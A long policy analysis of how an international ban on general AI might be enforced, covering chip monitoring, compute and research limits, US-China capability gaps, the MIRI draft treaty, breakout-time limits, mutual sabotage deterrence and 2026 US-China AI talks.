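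Enforcing limits on research would be harder than counting chips. Barnett suggests tracking the fairly small number of people who can advance the frontier of AI and interviewing them regularly, so that a secret project would struggle to recruit them unnoticed. But states may refuse to let inspectors into classified programmes. Research on narrow AI tools would also remain legal, and a better way to train a program that finds software flaws might work for general AI too.

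The model leaves out AI systems that speed up research without needing much more compute. If such systems exist when a ban begins and a state secretly keeps using them, the times in the table could be far too long.

### Which failures a government could reverse

Barnett describes 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to undo.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
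|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Tampering with the monitoring of chips |
| Compute limits | Algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI, or gains from running models for longer | Training spread over many sites; failed limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Building one; releasing one; releasing one that can run without people | | |
| Politics | | Economic dependence on AI and public support for it; changes among the great powers | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

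These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and Barnett stresses that nobody knows where the points of no return are. The pattern is still plausible, because governments can change a policy or rebuild a threat but cannot make people forget a method once it is public.

The table lists weak deterrence as a failure that governments can reverse. Barnett expects that leaders who are worried enough to restrain their own AI development will follow through against violators. The historical cases fit this loosely, since Britain had given up its own slave trade but the Allies had not disarmed.

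The worst failure on the list is the creation of a single dangerous model, because it would abruptly increase the lead the enforcer needs. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but it can run on a few. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model is gone. An enforcer that had been watching large data centres would then have to watch small clusters of chips everywhere.

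States can also prepare before a ban starts. Barnett warns that governments expecting one may stockpile chips to keep some unmonitored computing power. Negotiations would give them plenty of notice. Enforcers would track newly made chips, which come from a few factories, more easily than chips already sold and shipped.

A small stockpile of chips could provide enough computing power to match the training run of most of this year's Claude models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, cite estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, each about 0.76 times as powerful as an H100. If China hid 1% of them before a ban, it would have the equivalent of about 6,900 H100s, even if the enforcer accounted for the other 99%. At the speed assumed earlier, the hidden chips could perform 10²⁴ operations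 in about four days and 10²⁶ in about 14 months.

This calculation ignores breakdowns, power supply and the skill needed to run so many chips together, so a real project would take longer. But a stockpile gets more useful as algorithms improve. If their efficiency tripled every year, the same chips could do nine times as much after two years, at least until they wore out. Better methods of spreading one training run over many sites would make hidden chips harder to find.

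### The gap between American and Chinese models

For much of 2026 China seemed to be catching up. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models performed 6% worse than American ones in June, compared with an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, but Bloomberg's estimate also showed the gap narrowing.

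By December the gap looked much wider. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a score of 47, which put it twelfth. The company had changed its tests in late October, adding harder software and research tasks and more questions that developers had not seen. Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *Why Are American Large Models Ahead Again?*, notes that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the previous version. Qi thinks the new tests revealed a difference that the old ones had missed. If so, weaknesses in the old tests partly explain China's apparent progress earlier in the year.

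Time lags are more useful than percentages for judging enforcement because they show how soon a rival could have what the leader has now. Several studies estimate these lags for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed model on 3 December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about four months in September. For Chinese models in general, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a possible lag of up to nine months.

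A low score and a short lag can both be accurate if the leaders are improving very fast, because a model that matches their results from three months ago may score far below their current ones.

The measurement most relevant to the enforcer's own tools is of hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on tests of cyber skills and finds that the best open one, GLM-5.3, matched the leading closed models of six or seven months earlier. If an enforcer's AI were no better than the best commercial models, any government could download something similar about half a year later. Turchin's guess of one year looks generous by comparison. These studies cover only models that outsiders can test, though, and an intelligence agency might have better tools than companies sell.

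A rival that is six months behind stays six months behind for as long as both sides improve at the same speed, and catches up only if the leader slows down. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. An enforcer of a ban would be in a similar position with general AI because it would have stopped its own work, but it could keep improving its narrow tools.

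Rivals catch up partly by learning from the leader's models. Developers can train a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and American companies are now trying to stop others from doing this with their models. Under a ban, nobody would release more general models to learn from. Rivals would have to do more of the work themselves, so their progress beyond the level AI had reached when the ban began would probably be slower than recent lags suggest.

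### Chips and the test of denial

The United States has a much longer lead in chips than in models. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, each about a seventh as powerful, so its chips will have roughly 1/25 the total computing power of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030.

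Individual sites show a similar difference. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of its cooling equipment to work out how much power its buildings could use, and combined this with data on chip sales. They estimated that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, though the figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. The 81,000 estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, which SpaceX owns in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, which would still leave it far behind Colossus 2.

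China has enough buildings and electricity for data centres but is short of advanced chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, against 56 in the United States. The chip shortage makes American export controls an ongoing test of whether an enforcer can deny a rival what it needs. The controls date from October 2022 and cover the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them.

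Export controls seem to have delayed China by years. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits. Somala and Bye think Chinese replacements are unlikely before 2030. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, also limits production. Epoch AI, the research group behind these estimates, calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

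The controls also gave Chinese companies more reason to replace American products. Huawei plans to make up for weaker chips by linking 8,192 of them into one system and, from 2030, by stacking circuits. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that demand at home has left Huawei without enough chips to sell abroad. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones. Chan (2026) told the US Congress in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* that China was building up every layer of the industry, from chips to applications.

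It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused, since China had already been developing its own chips for years. Chinese chips are also far from fully replacing Western ones. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

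The enforcer can also choose to give up this lead. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. CFR puts Huawei even further behind Nvidia than Epoch AI does. It calculates that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it raised production a hundredfold, which is hard to reconcile with a 25-fold gap today. An enforcer would need to know how many chips China makes, and outsiders evidently disagree about the number.

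Denying China chips may also have encouraged the algorithmic progress that makes chips less important. Qi attributes much of China's rapid progress to companies that worked on efficiency because they had far less computing power than their American rivals. They then released many of their models for anyone to use. Algorithmic progress would make up for a 25-fold disadvantage in computing power in about 2.9 years if efficiency improved 3-fold a year, 1.8 years at 6-fold, and less than ten months at 60-fold. If general AI became possible on American hardware with today's methods, a rival with one twenty-fifth of the hardware would reach the same point after roughly that delay, depending on the rate of progress, even if it never built a better chip.

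A permanent ban has to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability. The weakness of denial as a way to enforce one is that a rival can reach that level even if the United States stays 25-fold ahead. That lead is more useful in a race, where the United States can always build something better.

### Why some leads last

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, 2019) argues that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to build battleships like Britain's *Dreadnought*. China has had far more trouble matching American stealth fighters, especially their engines, despite its spying and its enormous industry. Modern weapons have so many interacting parts that the knowledge of how to make them lies largely in the experience of teams and suppliers, which a spy can't get by stealing the plans.

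Chip-making fits this argument well. A handful of factories produce almost all of the most advanced chips, and they depend on a few suppliers of machines and memory. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. The argument may also fit some of the enforcer's other equipment, such as satellites and stealth bombers. It fits AI models much less well, because a stolen model works as well as the original and anyone with suitable chips can run it.

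The enforcer would have to use its advantage in chips while it lasted. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that production is becoming less concentrated, while devices that could measure a chip's use from inside it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. Without a ban, a hundredfold fall in training requirements takes 4.2 years even at the slow end of Barnett's range, so the devices might arrive after small, unmonitored clusters had become dangerous. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that strong export controls and security might let the United States control frontier AI without an international agreement, but they claim this only for the short term.

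A leader might also compound its advantage by using AI to do AI research. Qi thinks this may explain the new American lead, since better models would help American companies build the next ones faster. Outsiders have trouble checking this. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other developers. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations anyway. A foreign government trying to judge Anthropic's lead would know even less.

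### How the numbers might change under a ban

If automated research accounts for part of the current American advantage, an enforcer that obeyed its own ban would lose that part. The remaining lead would depend on narrow tools, and nobody has published comparable measurements for most of them. The cyber tests come closest, but they compare general-purpose models, some of which a ban might outlaw.

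The estimates of algorithmic progress are probably too high for a ban that limited research and stopped the growth of compute. They would be more accurate for a ban that controlled only large training runs, since scientists could then keep publishing better methods. An enforcer should also expect rapid improvement just after the ban starts, as people apply discoveries they have already made.

The chip gap would probably change least, because factories take years to build with or without a ban. But a ban enforced through chips would give other states another reason to make their own. It might also reduce private investment in advanced chips by removing the prospect of general AI, which would slow both the leader and its rivals. Current data cannot show which effect would be larger.

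## Treaty designs: what current proposals rely on to keep states compliant

An enforcer's lead in AI models might last only months, so a ban on general AI would need something more durable to keep states compliant. Unlike Turchin's plan, recent designs do not leave enforcement to a single dominant state. The most detailed one relies on the United States and China to enforce a treaty together. Others rely on early warning of a breakout, mutual threats of sabotage, or promises of restraint by the leading country. Several also rest on the hope that governments will fear general AI enough to keep the ban voluntarily.

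### The MIRI agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American research organisation best known for warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues that would prohibit superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much further development would produce such a system, so Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. In practice, their agreement would ban general AI.

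An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its first members, the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of a technical body that handled inspections and proposed changes to the limits. The stated reasons for starting with these two members are that no agreement could work without both countries and that a small council could act faster than a large one.

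Under the proposal, nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to give written approval for any run above 10²² operations, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list for such a run. The upper limit is about a third of the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The limit is low to leave a margin for algorithmic progress, but that margin is already shrinking. If training efficiency triples each year, as the proposal assumes, a permitted run today could produce a model about as capable as V3.

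Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to declared sites that inspectors could visit, but could leave smaller clusters where they were. At the speed assumed in the previous section, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a secret run on one small cluster would be too slow to matter. But if better algorithms lowered the compute needed for a dangerous model to 10²² operations, the same chips could train it in 18 days.

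The proposal would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. By its estimate, the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Anyone who reported a violation could claim asylum abroad. Work on narrow tools, such as self-driving cars, would continue.

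The table shows how well each part of the agreement might work if no country were strong enough to impose it on the others.

| Part of the agreement | What it involves | Without a dominant enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored chip sites | Inspectors visit every large cluster | Works as long as host countries let inspectors in |
| Training limits | No run above 10²⁴ operations, and approval above 10²² | Works if both leading countries keep lowering the limits |
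| Research limits | Interviews, auditors and protected whistleblowers | Works in part, since small secret projects are hard to find |
| Challenge inspections | Access to a suspected site within 24 hours | Fails against the United States or China, which can veto them |
| Protective Actions | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | Works against weak states, but could start a war between strong ones |
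| Withdrawal terms | A year's notice and the surrender of chips | Fails against a state strong enough to keep its chips |

### What the veto does to the agreement

Challenge inspections and formal findings that a country broke the rules both need the Council's approval, so the United States and China could each use the veto to protect themselves. If American intelligence found a suspicious building in China, China could veto the inspection without leaving the agreement. Baruch tried to close this loophole in 1946 by denying violators a veto over their own punishment.

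*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no such veto. Its council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. A majority can order an inspection anywhere. In principle, this is better suited to a world without a dominant enforcer, because the other members could act against the United States or China. But those two countries would be much less likely to sign it, and a majority vote would not force either of them to admit inspectors.

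A veto could also weaken the MIRI agreement without anyone breaking it. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can lower a training limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. As algorithms improve, a fixed limit allows more capable models, so a state that is waiting out the ban only has to keep refusing to lower it. The state could do this while letting inspectors in and reporting its chips on time, and could cite the burden on its companies as its reason.

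Between the two leading countries, the agreement would therefore depend mostly on each one's own ability to detect violations and respond to them. Each would run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the technical body learned. A country with credible evidence of a violation could take what the draft calls Protective Actions without the Council's permission. It would normally start with sanctions, but could go on to hack a project, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and stop once the threat had ended.

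Members also promise not to retaliate against measured Protective Actions. That promise might keep a third country out of a dispute, but neither the United States nor China seems likely to honour it if a missile hit one of its own data centres.

### Leaving the agreement and ending it

The MIRI agreement has no end date, but a member may leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year it would have to destroy or hand over its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms are much stricter than those of the NPT, under which North Korea could leave and keep its reactors.

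It is unclear who could make a major power comply with such a treaty. At the speed assumed earlier, China's Horinger data centre could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks, more than Anthropic used to train most of this year's Claude models. American sites could do it faster. A government that expelled the inspectors and started training might finish before the others had agreed on a response.

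Scher and colleagues accept some of this risk because they want people to keep using existing AI. They note that if countries dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a breakout might take a decade or more. The ban would then depend much less on an enforcer, since members would have years to notice a violation and respond. But dismantling the chips and factories would also destroy an industry worth trillions of dollars and take away many of the permitted services that make the ban easier to accept.

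The restrictions would end once the danger had passed. The suggested conditions include several years of success in solving alignment, the problem of making AI reliably act as its developers intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods would work for superintelligence, and governments would need a jointly monitored project to develop it. As Benoît and Krishna's work suggests, the prospect of that project could discourage cheating. But a government that doubted anyone would ever solve alignment would give that prospect little weight.

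The paper says the agreement should last as long as necessary, but admits that this "may not be practical". It raises concerns about countries that never join and about secret state projects inside those that do. A leader who suspected a secret project might have to choose between trusting the inspectors and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence first. Even a government that sincerely wanted the ban to last could therefore break it out of fear, which is a different danger from a government waiting out the ban.

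### Countries outside the agreement

In a separate post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that the agreement could work even if some countries refused to join, because the supply of AI chips depends on very few companies. American firms design most of the chips, TSMC makes almost all of them in Taiwan, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, countries outside the agreement would find it almost impossible to make the best chips.

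One proposed treaty would reward countries for joining. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved work, and the United States and China would pay much of the early cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face trade restrictions, and members might refuse to import their AI services.

Countries outside the treaty could still undermine it without making any chips. They might hire a few of the world's leading AI researchers, or host secret projects for member states. Their companies could undercut firms that had to follow the rules, and those firms would lobby their own governments to leave. Outside countries could also improve algorithms until they needed far fewer chips, although the team expects this to take a country with little computing power many years.

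The team points out that the outsiders' existing chips would wear out. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, outsiders would have to lose two-thirds of their chips annually for their effective computing power to stay constant. If they lost only a tenth, it would still grow 2.7-fold a year. Chip wear would therefore protect the coalition only if limits on research also greatly slowed algorithmic progress.

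The argument for a partial coalition is fairly convincing for countries that have few chips and cannot make their own, but it doesn't cover the United States or China leaving. Together, the two would have a lead in chips over everyone else that might last for decades, which is a much better basis for a ban than one country's lead in narrow tools. But CoCom depended on a similar unity among suppliers, and its members had a common enemy, whereas the United States and China would each be enforcing the ban alongside their main rival.

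### Limits set by breakout time

A proposal published online shortly before the American and Chinese presidents met in September 2026 would limit AI by breakout time, as the 2015 Iran deal did for uranium enrichment. Governments would set the limits so that a skilled and well-funded team would need two or three years to get from what the ban allowed to something gravely dangerous, such as AI that can improve itself without human help or AI that can help someone carry out a biological attack. When a new method shortened the breakout time, governments would tighten the limits to restore it.

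The proposal has a wide margin because nobody can predict AI progress well. If governments aimed for a breakout time of one year but overestimated it by a factor of three, they would have only four months to respond, whereas a three-year target would still leave them a year. The margin would need regular attention, because if better methods shortened a three-year breakout time by a quarter each year, it would be down to about 11 months after four years.

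This approach suits a ban without a dominant enforcer better than a fixed compute limit does. A long breakout time gives members early warning regardless of who has the best narrow tools. Governments would also notice the ban weakening if their experts' estimate of breakout time fell from three years to two, whereas a fixed limit of 10²⁴ operations stays the same even as the models it allows become more dangerous.

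States would dispute the estimate. Inspectors could calculate Iran's breakout time from its uranium stock and the number and type of its centrifuges. There is no comparable formula for AI, partly because each advance can speed up the next. A state waiting out the ban could argue that the experts were too cautious, and other members would struggle to prove it wrong.

Tightening the limits might also mean destroying existing models. The proposal suggests deleting at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and some of Anthropic's recent models, because they already speed up AI research. But nobody can delete the open-weight models that people around the world have downloaded. These are roughly three to seven months behind the best closed models, so deleting the closed ones would probably add only months to the breakout time. Most of a two- or three-year margin would have to come from deep cuts in how many chips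 each country could use.

The leading country would give up the most under this plan. It would have to delete models its rivals do not have, and its rivals might not believe it had deleted every copy. An enforcer that already expected to lose its lead in narrow tools might refuse a step that would make it lose that lead sooner.

### Mutual threats of sabotage

Some analysts would rely on force instead of a treaty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a 2025 strategy called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each great power would threaten to disable any project that might give a rival control of superintelligence or get out of anyone's control. Knowing this, no government would think such a project worth starting.

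MAIM's supporters expect a voluntary pause to fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, such as advanced hacking, and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They think states will break their treaties without a threat of force. They believe mutual sabotage is already the default, because large data centres are hard to hide and harder to defend. Spies could corrupt a model's training data or bribe its engineers, and if this failed, a government could attack the data centre's power supply or bomb the building.

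Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works best if each power can sabotage the others' AI projects and none can protect its own, so it doesn't need a dominant enforcer. A rival that caught up with the enforcer could make deterrence more stable by adding a second threat of sabotage.

However, MAIM depends on a balance between attack and defence that may not last. Barnett and Scher point out that projects would need enough security to keep terrorists from stealing a dangerous model, but not so much that foreign governments could no longer see or sabotage their work. Governments would also need red lines that everyone understood and could monitor, and the ability and will to attack whoever crossed them. A lawful improvement in narrow defensive tools could upset this balance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the situation would be dangerously unstable if it left governments with only the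 threat of missiles.

Sabotage may also delay a project without ending it. If a project needs 12 months of work and each successful attack destroys six months of progress, one attack would postpone completion to month 18. The saboteurs would then have to succeed at least once every six months for as long as the project continued, and its engineers would learn about its weaknesses from each attack. Supporters answer that the threat alone should deter most projects, and they see the standoff as a way to gain time for inspections and other agreements. They do not expect it to last for the decades that Scher and his colleagues think a ban might have to last.

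MAIM and treaties depend on each other more than their supporters' arguments suggest. The MIRI agreement relies on a threat of sabotage when diplomacy fails, while MAIM needs inspections so that governments can tell a harmless data centre from a dangerous one. Supporters of the two approaches differ mainly in how far they trust states to comply before anyone makes a threat.

### Sharing the power to switch chips off

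States could try to make enforcement less violent by building it into the chips. Scher and colleagues mention three ways to do this, though they leave them out of the main agreement:

- The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large clusters.
- New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working.
- Countries could put important clusters on the territory of a third country, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

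A switch would make the threat easier to believe, because a government would probably be more willing to turn off a data centre than to bomb it. It would also work for a country with a weak army. But whoever controlled the switch could use it for blackmail, and a fault or a hacker could shut down services that millions of people needed.

Spreading the power among several countries could reduce both risks. Suppose five countries hold keys, and chips keep working only if at least three approve. A country breaking the ban would need two others to keep approving its chips, and a country trying to blackmail a rival would need two others to join it in refusing. If a single refusal were enough to stop the chips, any member could blackmail a rival, and if all five had to refuse, a violator could keep its own chips running with its own vote.

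Of these designs, this one depends least on a dominant enforcer, because no country would need a technological lead to use its key. But it relies on every capable country's chips having the locks. Existing chips do not have them, and by the estimate in the previous section, suitable devices would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. China can also make its own chips. Members would still need inspectors to search for unlocked chips, and another way to deal with a country that kept them.

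### How a leader could reassure its rivals

Rivals have less reason to break a ban if they trust the enforcer not to abuse its position. *Demonstrating Restraint* sets out ways for the United States to earn that trust. The paper is about a country that builds powerful AI, not one that bans it, but an enforcer with much better surveillance and hacking tools would also need to earn its rivals' trust.

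A leading state can send a costly signal of the kind Fearon described, such as a public commitment that would damage its reputation if broken. It can also take actions that make later aggression difficult or impossible, which the paper calls foreclosure guarantees. There is some precedent for accepting such limits. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable, even though this made the forces less useful for winning a war.

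The paper describes two problems that a large advantage makes worse. First, the consequences of breaking a promise may seem serious today but trivial to a state that could dominate everyone else. An aggressive leading state could behave well until it had that advantage and then break its promise, much as a rival might wait out a ban. Second, a country's intentions change. Even if rivals trust the current American president, they may not trust the next one, or they may expect power to make the United States more aggressive. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the voters gained from it.

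A leading state can reassure its rivals more easily if its lead is temporary, because its promise not to abuse the lead has to hold only until they catch up. If a rival sees a 5% chance of abuse each year, the total risk is about 23% over a five-year lead and about 79% over a 30-year lead. A shrinking lead may therefore make other countries more willing to accept a ban, even though it also makes the ban harder to enforce.

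An enforcer could probably best reassure other states by accepting the ban's limits too. Under the MIRI agreement, Chinese inspectors would be present in American data centres and could refuse to approve an American training run, which is harder to fake than a speech. But this would not reassure China about American hacking tools, because the agreement does not restrict most narrow AI tools.

### Whether shared fear would make a ban self-enforcing

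If every capable government believed that general AI would probably kill its own people, none would need an enforcer to make it stop. Scher and colleagues rely on a milder version of this argument. They think a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade governments to halt, and that political will would follow if leaders understood the risk. They acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough.

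Unlike a technological lead, shared fear does not fade when a rival builds better software. It also works inside secret projects that foreign spies cannot reach, because an engineer who thinks a hidden training run could kill their children has a strong reason to report it. A promise of asylum would make reporting easier. Fear could also make the leading countries more willing to enforce the ban against others.

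People can fear a technology and build it anyway. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong at 10–25%, yet his company continues to build some of the most advanced models. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. According to Scher and colleagues, he has indicated that he joined the race because he believes the race would happen without him.

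These examples do not show that a ban would fail, since someone who is racing only because others are might be glad to stop if everyone stopped. In the formal models, it took a much higher risk to keep a government from joining a race than to keep it from starting one. A moderately frightened government needs confidence that its rivals have stopped too, so shared fear would make inspections more useful but would not replace them.

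The fear would also have to last. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that a new American government decides the danger is exaggerated, and the same chance in China. Over 20 years, the chance that at least one of them changes its mind is about 70%. A government might also conclude from some research that it had solved alignment when others disagreed. It would then stop fearing its own general AI, while its rivals would fear that AI more than ever.

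Fear alone would make a ban self-enforcing only if every capable government believed the danger was both very large and beyond its ability to manage. The MIRI agreement does not assume that they all believe this. If they did, its long list of inspections, penalties and military options would be unnecessary.

### What the United States and China have agreed so far

The US and Chinese governments have started to treat advanced AI as a shared danger but have not agreed to limit it. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports.

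Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the warning channel at the White House later that month, along with regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. The American name for these talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and quotes a Chinese government statement that calls them the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

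Bessent described the aims of the dialogue in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of AI, but warned against illusions about their differences. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

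Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 agreement that covered only nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but hadn't settled on a definition.

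Trump's other remarks suggest how much regulation he would accept. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In early November, Reuters reported, he said he did not mind them as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". If he thought general AI would probably kill Americans no matter who built it, he would have little reason to care about staying ahead.

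The United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips among the disputes the two leaders left unresolved, and analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the new limits could strain relations. Export controls would be part of enforcing a ban, but their current purpose is to keep the United States ahead. China may find it hard to believe that a treaty would change that purpose.

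This record counts against the claim that shared fear already makes restraint self-enforcing. It is weaker evidence about the future, because governments often begin with small steps. Scher and his colleagues describe a possible path to their agreement in which secure communication channels come in the second stage, well before any limits on training. The path also includes declarations of where large data centres are and joint work on ways to verify limits, but neither is among the reported results of the 2026 summits. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
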